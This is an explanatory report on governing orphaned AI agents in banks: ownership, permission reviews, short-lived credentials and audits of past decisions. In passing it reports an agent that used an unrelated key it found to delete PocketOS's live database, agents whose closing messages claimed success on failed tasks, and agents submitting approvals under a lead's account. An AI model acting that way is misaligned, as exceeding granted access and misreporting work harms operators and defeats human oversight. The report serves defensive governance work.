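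If "dormant" means the 60-day group, about 19 in every 100 enabled agents were idle and could be started by a stranger. Across all the agents, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger. Idle agents therefore do not look much more exposed than busy ones, but fewer people are likely to notice if an idle one starts.

Long schedules probably explain some of the idleness. A quarterly job runs about every 91 days, so a check on a random day would find it idle for more than 60 days, and therefore "dormant", about one time in three. A yearly job would look dormant about five times in six. With a 180-day threshold, quarterly jobs no longer look dormant, and yearly jobs do about half the time. Few agents are likely to run only once a year, so most of the 44% had probably fallen out of use. The 180-day figure is therefore better evidence of abandonment than the more striking 60-day figure.

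A bank can avoid most of these false alarms by comparing each process's last run with its schedule. A nightly job that has not run for a week deserves attention sooner than a quarterly job that has not run for 80 days.

Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them. That may be right, but the figures measure idleness, not ownership. Suppose that in the invented bank, 30 of the 47 agents found by the search had not run in 60 days, that 11 of those 30 were orphans, and that four agents in regular use were also orphans. A dormancy count would flag 19 agents that have owners and miss the four orphans in regular use, including the payment-repair agent, the most dangerous orphan in the division.

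The other prominent figure, 82%, has changed meaning as people repeated it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that 82% of organisations in a 2026 survey found unapproved agents running, and that only one in five had a process for retiring them. They caution that the survey is rough and came from a vendor of control tools.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports a survey of IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The survey received 418 online responses in January 2026, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026).

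Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of the organisations surveyed had discovered, in the past year, at least one agent or workflow that security or IT "did not previously know about". This doesn't show that nobody had approved the agents, because a department head may have approved one without telling IT. Nor were the agents necessarily orphans, because their builders may still have been using them. The press release's headline says that enterprises "have" unknown agents, but an organisation that found one and registered it the next morning would still count towards the 82%.

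The figure also depends on how hard organisations look. A firm that never searches finds nothing and is counted in the other 18%. One discovery is enough to count, so a bank with 5,000 registered agents and one stray is treated the same as a firm that has no register at all. In the survey, 68% of organisations had high confidence in their visibility of their agents, which the Cloud Security Alliance interprets as misplaced. Some of those respondents may have been confident because their searches were turning up agents.

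Only 21% of respondents reported a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retire them. A firm without a formal process may still retire agents properly, but these answers suggest that many would struggle to prove it.

Surveys differ on how common security incidents involving AI agents are. In the Token survey, 65% of organisations reported one in the past year. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the company Zenity, nearly half had experienced one. Different questions or respondents may explain the gap.

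Arrakis and Token both sell remedies for the problem they measured, so they have a reason to choose definitions that make it look large. Arrakis's customers are also not a random sample of firms. They may have more problems than average if trouble led them to buy the product, or fewer if they take security more seriously than most. None of these figures is specific to banks.

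## Giving each process an accountable owner

The invented bank first has to decide what an owner does, and then find people able to do it. It could add 52 names to its inventory in an afternoon, but that would clear the list of orphans without putting anyone in control of the payment-repair agent.

### Four roles under one word

An analyst who writes a script for their own desk usually also uses it, manages its access key and answers for what it does. As the script becomes part of daily business, these roles pass to different people, and staff may call any of them the "owner".

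| Role | What the person does | In the payment-repair example |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Designs and writes the process | The analyst who left 90 days ago |
| Operator | Works with it from day to day | The clerks who take the payments the agent passes on |
| Technical custodian | Looks after its server, service account and keys | A team in the IT department |
| Accountable owner | Decides whether it should exist, what it may do and when it ends, and answers for its decisions | Nobody |

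Nothing looks wrong because the clerks and the IT team still do their jobs. If a customer complains about a returned payment, the custodian can show that the server was working but not whether the agent should have returned the money.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes the power to run an agent and shut it down from the mandate, which is the agent's authority to act for someone. When a bank buys an agent, the vendor may hold that power while the bank holds the mandate. Withdrawing the mandate ends the agent's authority but does not switch it off, so the bank needs its own accountable owner for the agent and a contract that obliges the vendor to shut it down on request.

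### A person, a post or a team

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person with defined authority behind each decision, and do not accept a committee, a function or a job title instead. They want someone who can explain the decision afterwards, but do not mean to blame one person for an institution's failure. Naming a person also has a practical advantage, because the personnel system records when someone resigns but not when a team forgets a script.

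A post, such as head of payment operations, remains when the person in it leaves. But a new head may inherit thirty processes without being told about any of them, and the post can fall vacant or disappear in a reorganisation.

A team can cover holidays and nights. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook assigned owners to its files, data tables and scheduled jobs. An owner could be an individual, a team or an on-call rotation, in which engineers take turns responding to faults. Individuals and rotations mattered most. The engineer on duty can restart a failed job at night, but may not know whether the bank still needs it.

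The most workable arrangement is probably to name one person as the accountable owner and have the team supply a deputy who can stop the process out of hours. When the owner leaves, the institution asks the next holder of the post to take over, but that person does not become the owner automatically.

Ownership changes often enough that the procedure has to be quick. Ahlgren and colleagues counted about 10,000 changes of owner in four months among roughly 100,000 scheduled data jobs at Facebook. The company was running a campaign to tidy up ownership at the time, so ordinary turnover is probably lower. At the rate they counted, the invented division's 331 processes would see about 100 changes a year, or two a week.

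### Passing a process to a successor

1. A manager records a resignation or a move to another department, and the personnel system passes the news on that day. Starting at notice, not on the last day, leaves some weeks in which the leaver can still explain things nobody wrote down.
2. The inventory flags every process under the leaver's name. The flag stays until a new owner accepts.
3. The bank proposes a successor, starting with the post and then looking for people whose work connects them to the process.
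4. The candidate takes a short test, ideally with the leaver in the room. Someone outside the department asks the questions, since the leaver's manager has a reason to want a quick signature.
5. If the candidate passes, the bank records the name and date, and the technical custodian replaces any key the leaver could have copied.
6. If nobody has passed by the last day, the leaver's manager holds the process for up to 30 days, with authority to restrict or stop it but not to extend that period. After that, the custodian switches it off.

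Software can help with the third step. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that search work tickets, code history, staff directories and activity logs for the people behind a cloud resource, such as a database or a server. They tested the system on 100 resources at one organisation that did not use the standard tags for recording owners. It found at least one confirmed person for 99 of them, compared with 89 for a general-purpose AI agent that had no information about the organisation.

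Both systems did well where a record named someone. Where no record did, Gilat and colleagues' system found 117 of the 123 people who had worked directly on the resources, and the general-purpose agent found 47. The search cost about $0.63 per resource, so running it on the invented bank's 52 orphans would cost about $33, not counting the initial setup.

Gilat and colleagues work for the security company Sola Security, and their test covers only part of what a bank needs. An AI model confirmed the matches, and the 123 people include only those found by at least one of the two systems. Their system ranks builders, operators and people who answer for a resource equally, so its list mixes the four roles. It also drops anyone who has left, so a process whose only contributor has left may produce no strong candidate.

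A bank should let people refuse ownership of a process, even when they seem a good match. At Facebook, people could reject a proposed ownership, pass it to someone else or escalate it, and Ahlgren and colleagues trained their software on those responses. If three sensible candidates all say that the process has nothing to do with them, the bank may not need it.

### The acceptance test

The test has four questions. For the payment-repair agent, the answers might run as follows:

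| Question | An answer that fails | An answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | "It helps with payments." | It repairs payments that the bank's systems reject, so that clerks handle only the doubtful ones. |
| What may it do? | Reads out the agent's own description | It can correct, resend and return payments. It uses 6 of its 40 permissions, and nobody has justified the other 34. |
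| How do you read its record? | "IT keeps the logs." | Opens yesterday's log, picks a returned payment and explains whether returning it was right. |
| How do you stop it? | "I'd ring the help desk." | Stops it in a quiet hour, checks that no more payments move and sends the waiting ones to the clerks. |

Suppose the bank first asks the analyst's former manager to own the agent. The manager has the authority to shut it down but cannot understand its log. A senior clerk, who handles the payments the agent passes on, spots a bad decision within minutes but has no authority to stop the agent. The manager spends a morning with the clerk and the IT custodian and passes the test on the second attempt, and the clerk becomes deputy.

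Neither can explain why the agent returns every rejected payment under €20 instead of repairing it, so the accurate inventory entry is "reason unknown". The new owner has the agent pass those payments to a clerk until the payments department decides on a rule.

### Authorisation with an expiry date

Passing a review shows what somebody knew on one day. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to prompt further review. They observe that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it, so they would give each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions that purpose needs, and a date on which the agent stops unless someone renews it. They compare the date to a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse unless the legislature renews it.

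An expiring authorisation ends even if everyone forgets about it, whereas a Google Cloud key that never expires keeps working.

A shorter authorisation term also limits the damage when the personnel signal fails. If an agent makes 200 decisions a day and its authorisation is renewed just before its owner leaves, it can make at most 6,000 unowned decisions under a 30-day term and 18,000 under a 90-day term, which is the payment-repair agent's current limit.

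*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership from delegation. Ownership ties an agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act, which the owner can withdraw early. If only the delegation lapses, the owner is still accountable for what the agent did before it stopped.

Automatic stops will interrupt useful work when an owner is on holiday, but warnings to the owner and deputy would prevent most of these interruptions. The bank can also choose what happens at a stop. The payment-repair agent, for example, could pass every payment to a clerk. For processes such as fraud monitoring, where an interruption may do more harm than an absent owner, the expiry should instead be sent to a senior manager with a deadline for resolving it. The expiry timer also has to run in a system the agent cannot change.

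### The sponsor in Microsoft's identity system

In Entra, Microsoft's identity system, an agent's accountable owner is called the "sponsor". The sponsor decides whether the agent is still needed and what access it should have. Microsoft's documentation uses "owner" for a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials, which is the custodian's role. A bank that copied Entra's owner field into its own inventory would therefore record the wrong person. Agent identities and the templates that produce them must have a sponsor. Owners are optional and can be other software.

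When a user creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, the system records that user as the sponsor. The builder is then also the accountable owner by default, and the agent loses both if that person resigns.

A sponsor can also be a group, and an agent can have up to 100 sponsors. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) limits which groups qualify so that administrators can quickly and reliably find out who is responsible for an agent. A list of 100 names would not help them much. Groups whose membership follows a rule, such as everyone in payment operations, update automatically when staff transfer. But a reorganisation could leave such a group with no members, and Ahlgren and colleagues count anything with an empty set of owners as unowned.

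Sponsors can disable an agent, delete it in a way that others can undo, and change who the sponsors are. According to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which records a September change to Microsoft's documentation, they cannot switch a disabled agent back on. That seems right for payments, since a mistaken stop makes extra work for the clerks, while a mistaken restart may send money. But some sponsors may hesitate to stop an agent if they have to find an administrator to undo a mistake.

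Expiry works through access packages, bundles of permissions that can have an end date. Microsoft says the sponsor is notified before that date and can request an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access. This is close to Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal, except that the agent itself does not stop. Permissions that the agent inherits from its template are separate from the package. An agent can also request a package for itself, so the approver needs to be a person who might refuse.

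When an administrator asked in May about periodic checks that agents are still in use, Microsoft (2026) answered that firms could require such reviews but still handled them manually. By the autumn it was previewing policies for periodic reconfirmation, a minimum number of sponsors and grace periods, according to the documentation change log *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. Another preview disables agents after 90 idle days, so it would never apply to the payment-repair agent.

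### How ownership fails

Rosenbacke and colleagues call even a correctly named owner decoration if the record behind the name cannot change anything. A bank can check for this by asking a random sample of listed owners the four questions. A sample of 20 is enough to expose a bad register but not to certify a good one, because even if all 20 pass, up to 14% of the rest could still fail, at 95% confidence.

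Reassignment to the leaver's manager creates such names automatically. Microsoft recommends workflows that alert the new sponsor, and says they secure a human acknowledgement. But the tasks it lists for these workflows e-mail the manager and co-sponsors and transfer the sponsorship, without waiting for a reply. The bank's own inventory should therefore show the manager as "proposed" until they have passed the test.

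A manager can also inherit more processes than one person can look after. At half an hour per test, testing 300 processes takes 150 hours, or about four working weeks, before any renewals. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) already doubt that firms can keep human oversight of every agent and its decisions. If the bank limits the number of processes per owner, it will have to spread them among more owners or retire some. It should begin with those that can move money, and it can switch off low-risk scripts that nobody claims.

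Renewal by habit is harder to see, because the records look complete. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines how a fintech startup approved changes to its software. Once the company required approval before a change could be added to the main program, every change had one. But AI agents had submitted the approval for 71 of them, and every approval from the lead's account in that phase came from an agent. The records showed which account approved each change and when, but not who made the decision.

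A renewal button could fail in the same way. Asking the owner for something that differs each time, such as one recent decision they disagreed with, would help, as would requiring a sign-in that the owner's AI assistant cannot perform. The bank should also count how many renewals end in a refusal or a cut in permissions. If 400 renewals in a row change nothing, the owners are probably not reviewing the processes.

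### Whether any of this works

No published study seems to have measured whether sponsors, acceptance tests or expiry dates reduce the number of orphaned processes at a firm. Gilat and colleagues tested the search for candidate owners, but not what those people did afterwards. Ahlgren and colleagues reported that Facebook had deployed its system, but gave no figures for its accuracy or any fall in incidents. Microsoft's pages describe what its software does. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the theories they draw on do not show that their measures will work.

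The case for expiry dates is still fairly strong, because a process that has stopped can't make decisions that nobody is accountable for. Nobody knows how often owners would renew without looking, or how many useful processes would stop by accident. A large bank could find out by introducing expiry dates in one division six months before another, running the same search for orphaned processes in both, and counting the outages.

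## Reviewing what a process is allowed to do

The payment-repair agent now has an owner, but it still holds 40 permissions and needs only 6 for its everyday work. The owner has to decide what to do about the other 34. Removing one the agent needs could delay customers' payments, while keeping a dangerous one could let the agent, or a thief who gets its key, send money to the wrong account.

### How permissions pile up

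Staff add a permission when something doesn't work without it, but an unneeded permission breaks nothing, so nobody thinks to remove it. Many agents also start with too much access. Delinea (2026), which sells identity-security software, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that in half of cases the organisation let an agent act with the rights of whoever launched it instead of giving it narrower rights of its own.

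Temporary access tends to remain after the work it was granted for is finished. A reconciliation job might get the right to change the ledger for one weekend's data migration and still have it three years later. Help Net Security reported that 42% of the IT and security leaders in the Delinea survey said their organisation had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Some of these organisations may remove it by hand. Delinea sells tools that limit how long access lasts, and its survey was not specific to banks.

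An agent can also gain abilities after its launch. In the same survey, 34% of IT respondents said that their organisation's latest grant of access to an AI tool was made by a business team without oversight or by an employee without formal approval. Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside software. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 14% of organisations let agents connect this way without restriction. Of the majority that keep an approved list, just under half have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits it. If a supplier adds a function to a tool already on the list, the agent may be able to use it the same day, with no change at the bank to prompt a review.

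An agent can do still more by borrowing another program's access, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes it as an intermediary acting with authority the original requester may not have. Suppose the payment-repair agent cannot open customers' credit files but can send questions to a customer-service agent that can. If the second agent answers anyone who asks, the payment-repair agent can in effect read credit files, though its own list of permissions will not show this. Rights ought to shrink each time one agent passes a task to another, but South notes that chains of agents lack clear mechanisms for this.

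Shared logins have a similar effect. If one agent needs ten permissions and another needs twelve different ones, a shared account gives each of them all 22. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 43% said their organisation used shared or generic service accounts for agents and 31% said it let agents run under a person's identity. Respondents could name more than one arrangement.

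An agent may pick up a credential that nobody meant it to have. According to Clubic, an agent working in a test environment ran into a login error, found a key unrelated to its task and used it to delete PocketOS's live database. A reviewer who looked only at the permissions PocketOS had assigned to the agent would not have predicted this.

OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for non-human identities ranks improper offboarding first and also includes overprivileged identities. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10* notes that OWASP supports the list with breaches involving non-human identities, including those at Microsoft in 2024 and at the login provider Okta in 2023.

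### Least privilege and separation of duties

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the permissions its purpose requires, and only for as long as it needs them. Separation of duties means that no person or program can complete a risky transaction alone. For example, a clerk who can change a supplier's bank details should not also be able to release money to that supplier. A dishonest clerk would then need an accomplice, and a colleague might catch an honest clerk's typing mistake.

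Least privilege is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a scheduled job. South points out that approving a flexible agent's access in advance conflicts with the principle, because the approver has to allow for steps nobody can foresee. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put the problem to the industry in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST. They asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may be unpredictable, and whether permissions can adjust when an agent gains new tools.

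The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*), but it has not issued final guidance, so a bank has to work out its own answer for now. One practical approach is to limit an agent's effects instead of listing its steps. The owner of the payment-repair agent cannot predict which records it will consult about a particular payment, but can decide which fields it may change and how much money it may release.

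Separation of duties can fail even when every individual permission looks reasonable. The investment adviser Two Sigma trades securities for its clients using computer models. Staff had access to the models' parameters, the stored numbers that help determine a model's forecasts, and the firm knew about this weakness for years without correcting it. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that Two Sigma had settled charges of failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its models, along with related compliance and supervisory failures and a separate breach of the whistleblower protection rule. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the harmed funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties.

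The agency later sued the model developer Jian Wu. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 Wu secretly altered at least 14 models he had created or helped create, after which they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. Wu allegedly told the firm that the forecasts were unique. According to the complaint, the changes led Two Sigma to make trades it had not intended, harming certain clients by at least $165 million, and Wu collected millions of dollars in incentive pay. Federal prosecutors announced criminal charges against him on the same day.

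Wu's models were not orphans, since their author still worked at the firm. A routine access review would probably have approved Wu's access because a model developer needs to work on models. The reviewer would have had to ask more specifically whether a developer could change a live model without anyone else's agreement.

A person and an AI agent can between them hold permissions that no one person is allowed to combine. Suppose a clerk may change payee details but not release payments, and can also give instructions to an agent that releases them. The clerk can then do both, though neither the clerk's permissions nor the agent's would look wrong if reviewed separately.

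### Reviewing the payment-repair agent

The agent's owner, its deputy and the IT custodian begin by listing everything the agent can reach, including permissions that come through a role or group, tools it can use, other agents it can call, and keys stored where it can read them. They describe each permission in plain words, because "can change the account number saved for a payee" is easier to judge than a role code.

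Next they compare the list with the permissions the agent has used. The logs for the last 90 days show six in use: reading rejected payments, looking up bank codes, correcting a payment, resending it, returning it to the sender and passing it to a clerk. If the bank removed the other 34, the agent would work normally until 31 December, when it also has to move unresolved payments into a holding account so that the bank can close its books. Any review between April and late December that covered only the previous 90 days would miss this task.

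The team therefore examines 13 months of logs, which cover a full business cycle and allow for a year-end task that runs a few days early or late. They find a seventh permission that was used once. The logs show only the date and the action, but the deputy, a senior clerk, recognises the year-end close. If the agent had been running for only eight months, the logs would not have helped, and the team would have had to go through the finance department's calendar.

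Logs have other gaps. Some systems record changes but not reads, so a permission to view data may look unused even if the agent relies on it every day. Emergency permissions may go unused for years because there has been no emergency. And an AI agent may use a permission it doesn't need, for example by opening a customer's file because it was available and seemed relevant. For each permission in use, the owner should ask whether the task could be done without it.

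The team sorts the 40 permissions as follows:

| What the permissions allow | Number | Used in 90 days | Used in 13 months | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday repair work | 6 | 6 | 6 | Keep, but narrow two |
| Move unresolved payments to the holding account | 1 | 0 | 1 | Grant for the year-end close only |
| Recall a payment sent in error | 1 | 0 | 0 | Remove; clerks do this by hand |
| Change customers' saved payee details | 3 | 0 | 0 | Remove at once |
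| Approve payments above the normal limit | 2 | 0 | 0 | Remove at once |
| Create keys and grant permissions | 4 | 0 | 0 | Remove at once |
| Read customer records unrelated to repairs | 23 | 0 | 0 | Remove |
| Total | 40 | 6 | 7 | Keep 7, remove 33 |

Before removing anything, the team looks for dangerous combinations of permissions. Forty permissions make 780 possible pairs, too many to discuss one by one, so banks usually keep a list of actions that one account must never combine. The clearest match here is changing saved payee details and releasing a payment. With both permissions, the agent could replace a supplier's account number and then pay a genuine invoice into the new account. A check against the supplier's saved details would find nothing wrong, because the payment would match them.

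Removing the three payee permissions breaks up that pair, but the six permissions in daily use include a similar pair. The agent can both correct and resend a payment. If it can correct every field, it can change the account number on a rejected payment and send the money to the new account. A review based only on usage would keep both permissions, because the agent uses them about as often as any other.

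The agent needs both powers to do its job, so the team narrows them. The agent may now correct only the receiving bank's code. Before a payment goes out, a separate program compares the payee's name, the account number and the amount with the customer's original instruction, and stops the payment if any differ. A clerk releases anything above €10,000. The checking program runs under its own account, and the agent has no permission to change the program. A second AI agent would be a weaker checker, particularly if the same person instructs both agents.

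The agent may still share its copied role with the colleague's project, and editing that role could break the colleague's work, so the IT custodian creates a new role for the agent with only the permissions it needs. The custodian removes the nine most dangerous permissions the same day. The other 24 are switched off reversibly, in batches over several weeks, so that staff can restore one within minutes if a payment gets stuck. The year-end permission will switch on automatically for a few days around 31 December, and the owner will get a reminder beforehand to check that it has switched on.

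Then the team retests the agent in a copy of the payments system. They replay last month's rejected payments and those from the previous 31 December. An AI agent may not make the same choices each time, so they run the batch several times. They also add payments the agent should not be able to repair, such as one with a wrong account number, to check that the system refuses the change and the payment reaches a clerk.

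The team also needs to watch what the agent does after a refusal. A scheduled job that lacks a permission usually fails with an error message, but an AI agent may look for another way to do the task. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about identity and AI agents, warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit vulnerabilities or find orphaned credentials that give it more access. The PocketOS agent found its key after a failed login. Payment-repair passes the test only if it hands the payment over and stops. If it starts trying other tools, the bank should look for stray keys it can reach before putting it back into use.

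At the end, the owner writes a one-line reason beside each of the seven remaining permissions so that the next reviewer can check whether the reason still holds. The bank should repeat the review at whatever interval its supervisors expect, and also whenever the agent gets a new tool, owner or task.

### Why ordinary access reviews miss the problem

Most large firms already run access reviews, in which software typically sends each manager a list of their staff's permissions to approve or remove. A service account has no manager, so it may not appear on any list. If the bank asks the IT custodian to review the account instead, the custodian can confirm that the account is active and that the server needs it, but not whether the payments department still wants the agent to release money.

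The number of permissions makes careful review unlikely. A manager with 12 staff who hold 60 permissions each has 720 lines to check. At ten seconds a line, that takes two hours, while approving everything with one button takes a moment. Role names often don't make clear what a role allows, and the list may not show when anyone last used a permission. Managers also have an incentive to approve, because a colleague will soon complain if they remove something the team needs, but they usually see no consequence from keeping an unneeded permission.

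An access review can miss problems even when every manager finishes it on time. In October, Delinea (2026) published a separate survey of 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the US and UK. It found that 95% were confident their access controls would withstand an external audit, but 26% reported access findings that had recurred in consecutive years and 25% had findings that had been open for three years or more. Some respondents must have been confident despite a known, unresolved problem. Only 46% continuously monitored the combined access that a person or program has across different applications, where a forbidden combination is easiest to overlook. For example, a bank can review its payments system and its customer database separately, and do both reviews correctly, without noticing that one service account can change an address in the customer database and approve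 a refund in the payments system.

Cequence Security, which also sells protection for AI agents, reports an even wider gap. In its survey with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% of organisations gave agents least-privilege access from the start. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which some reviewed periodically and others never reviewed. Firms with thorough reviews might have some grounds for confidence, but the confidence of many others depends on reviews of the kind described above.

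In a review built around processes, the owner would say what the process is for, the custodian would supply the usage records, and someone outside the department would check the combinations of permissions. This takes longer. If the payment-repair review takes three people a day each, reviewing all 331 processes in the invented division the same way would take 993 person-days, more than four people's full-time work for a year. The bank would have to reserve the full review for processes that can move money, change customer records or send confidential data out, and use a shorter one for the rest.

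### Short-lived credentials and their cost

Reviews correct permissions only periodically. Between reviews, an agent can use all its permissions, and so can anyone who steals its key. Short-lived credentials reduce this exposure. The agent requests a token from a central service for each task instead of keeping a permanent key. The service checks the request against the bank's rules and issues a token that works for one kind of action, in one system, for perhaps five minutes.

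NIST describes the main parts of this approach as available today. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access, supports tokens that carry narrow permissions and that only the intended system will accept. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request more precise permissions than older tokens allowed, so a token could be limited to a particular payment and amount. Another, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to the program that requested it, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. NIST says that granting access only when a task needs it is still far from universal.

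An unattended process can keep requesting new tokens, so the bank should connect the token service to its inventory. If the owner's authorisation expires without renewal, the service then refuses the next request, and the agent loses access within minutes. The bank also has to withdraw the old permanent key, or the agent could keep using it.

All this costs money and takes effort. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals, 43% said that handling logins and credentials for a typical agent took one to ten days of engineering work, and 32% did not know how long it took. The invented division has 49 agents on its two lists, so at that rate it could expect to spend 49 to 490 working days on them. This is only a rough guide, because respondents estimated the whole job of managing an agent's credentials rather than the extra work of making them short-lived.

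Older systems are a particular obstacle because a mainframe designed around fixed passwords may not accept tokens. In March, Delinea (2026) reported that 59% of organisations lacked a viable alternative to standing privileged access for software accounts and AI agents. Delinea surveyed more than 2,000 IT decision-makers at firms using or testing AI, and it sells such alternatives, but the result is consistent with NIST's account. A bank can put a gateway in front of the old system, so that the agent presents a token to the gateway and only the gateway stores the password. The gateway then needs its own owner and reviews.

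The whole bank also comes to depend on the token service. If the service fails, every process that uses it stops as soon as its current token expires. South notes that a task may outlast its token, so the bank needs a way to renew access partway through without giving the agent broader rights than it started with.

The payment-repair agent handles 200 payments a day, so a clerk who had to approve each token would soon stop reading the requests. NIST compares this to an attack on staff logins in which a thief sends approval requests to an employee's phone until the employee accepts one to make them stop. It is better for software to apply the routine limits and send a clerk only the payments above €10,000. If those are one payment in twenty, the clerk sees ten a day and has time to look at each.

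## Reviewing the decisions it has been making

The payment-repair agent's owner has cut its permissions, but that doesn't correct any mistakes in the 18,000 decisions the agent made during the 90 days when nobody was responsible for it. Some decisions may have been wrong because of how the analyst built the agent. The agent may also have started making errors partway through, even though nobody changed the code.

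### How behaviour changes while the code stays the same

An AI agent usually relies on a model that a vendor hosts, so the vendor can change the agent's behaviour from outside the bank. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers update hosted models without always publishing a list of changes, and retire versions within 12 to 18 months of release. A bank's change control starts when somebody at the bank proposes a change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a vendor's release is not a change event inside the firm, so nothing prompts a retest. Even an unchanged model can start to behave differently. *Silent Updates* (2026) gives the examples of undisclosed changes to a safety filter or to the rules that decide which model handles a request.

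A silent change is hard to prove from a single failure. In a small manual trial of Anthropic's models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests a silent change to the vendor's infrastructure as a possible cause. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a bank has to know how much the answers normally vary. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) measures this variation for financial tasks. It checks facts as well as wording, because an error such as $1.05 million instead of $1.00 million may change only one character.

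The other causes lie inside the bank or among its customers. If two foreign banks merge and retire some of their bank codes, the agent may receive more rejected payments of a kind that was rare when the analyst tested it. The payments department may shorten the time limit for returning a payment while the agent's instructions still contain the old one. The clerk who handled the agent's doubtful payments may move to another team, leaving them to pile up in a queue that no one opens, though the agent's log would show each one as correctly passed on.

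### How rules, models and agents fail

A fixed rule treats the same input the same way every time. If a lending rule still applies last year's minimum income, it gives the wrong result for every applicant whose income falls between the old figure and the new one, and for no one else. A reviewer who finds one such case can search for all the others.

One default is little evidence against a statistical model, because a borrower with a 5% estimated chance of default may default even if the estimate was sound. The reviewer therefore has to look at groups of loans. Of 1,000 loans rated at 5%, about 50 should default, and 90 defaults would suggest that the borrowers or the economy had changed. US supervisory guidance on models covers this kind of monitoring. Defaults can take years to appear, so the reviewer should also compare current applicants with the people whose data trained the model. The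 bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

An AI agent may handle 99 similar cases well and the next one badly, then get that one right on a second attempt. It may also report that it finished a task when it did not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 test runs of agents handling customer-service tasks. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those their closing message reported success. An agent might tell a customer that a refund was on its way when the database held no record of one. A reviewer therefore has to check an agent's decisions against the payment system's records instead of relying on the agent's report.

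### The look-back review

1. The bank fixes the unreviewed period. It starts after the last review that somebody can prove, which may be well before the builder resigned. In the invented case, the analyst checked a batch of decisions every Friday until the last day at work, so the period is 90 days. The owner also notes when the model, the instructions or the payments policy changed during that time.
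2. The IT custodian gathers the agent's log, the payment system's records, the customers' original instructions, complaints, and any corrections that clerks made. The totals should agree. If the payment system shows 18,140 actions under the agent's account and the log shows 18,000, somebody has to find the other 140.
3. The owner writes down what counts as an error before anyone starts reading. Otherwise reviewers may adjust the standard as they go.
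4. A reviewer checks a random sample, and then the decisions that could have done the most damage.
5. The bank corrects the harm by recovering or resending money, refunding charges and telling the customers affected. Each error also becomes a search through all 18,000 decisions for others with the same cause.
6. The owner sets up continuing checks, so that the next unreviewed period does not begin the following day.

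The search in step 5 matters because software can repeat one mistake many times. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of agent incidents, describes an app-building agent from Lovable that wrote a login check backwards, letting in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

### What a clean sample of 300 shows

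Suppose a senior clerk checks 300 decisions drawn at random from the 18,000 and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that all 300 are right is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/300, or 1%. The clerk can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%, meaning that between zero and about 180 of the 18,000 decisions are wrong.

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it works for any fairly large sample with no errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) applied it to an automated monitor that caught none of 23 known defects, and put its catch rate at no more than 13%. If the clerk had found one error in the 300, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%, or some 280 decisions. Lowering the limit to roughly 18 decisions would take an error-free sample of 3,000.

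A random sample is as likely to include a €40 payment as a €400,000 one. If ten of the 18,000 decisions sent large sums to the wrong account, a random sample of 300 would miss all ten about 85% of the time. The reviewer should therefore check every payment above €10,000, which at ten a day comes to 900. The program that now compares outgoing payments with customers' instructions can also check the account numbers in all 18,000 decisions. The reviewer should also check every payment that led to a complaint or a second rejection, and the small payments that the agent returned for reasons nobody could explain.

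If the agent changed partway through the period, the decisions it made after the change need a separate sample. Suppose the vendor replaced the model on day 60 and the agent made 6,000 decisions in the remaining 30 days. Only about 100 of the 300 sampled decisions would come from those days. Even if all 100 were correct, the error rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean 180 wrong decisions. If 300 decisions sampled from those 30 days alone were all correct, that upper limit would fall to 60.

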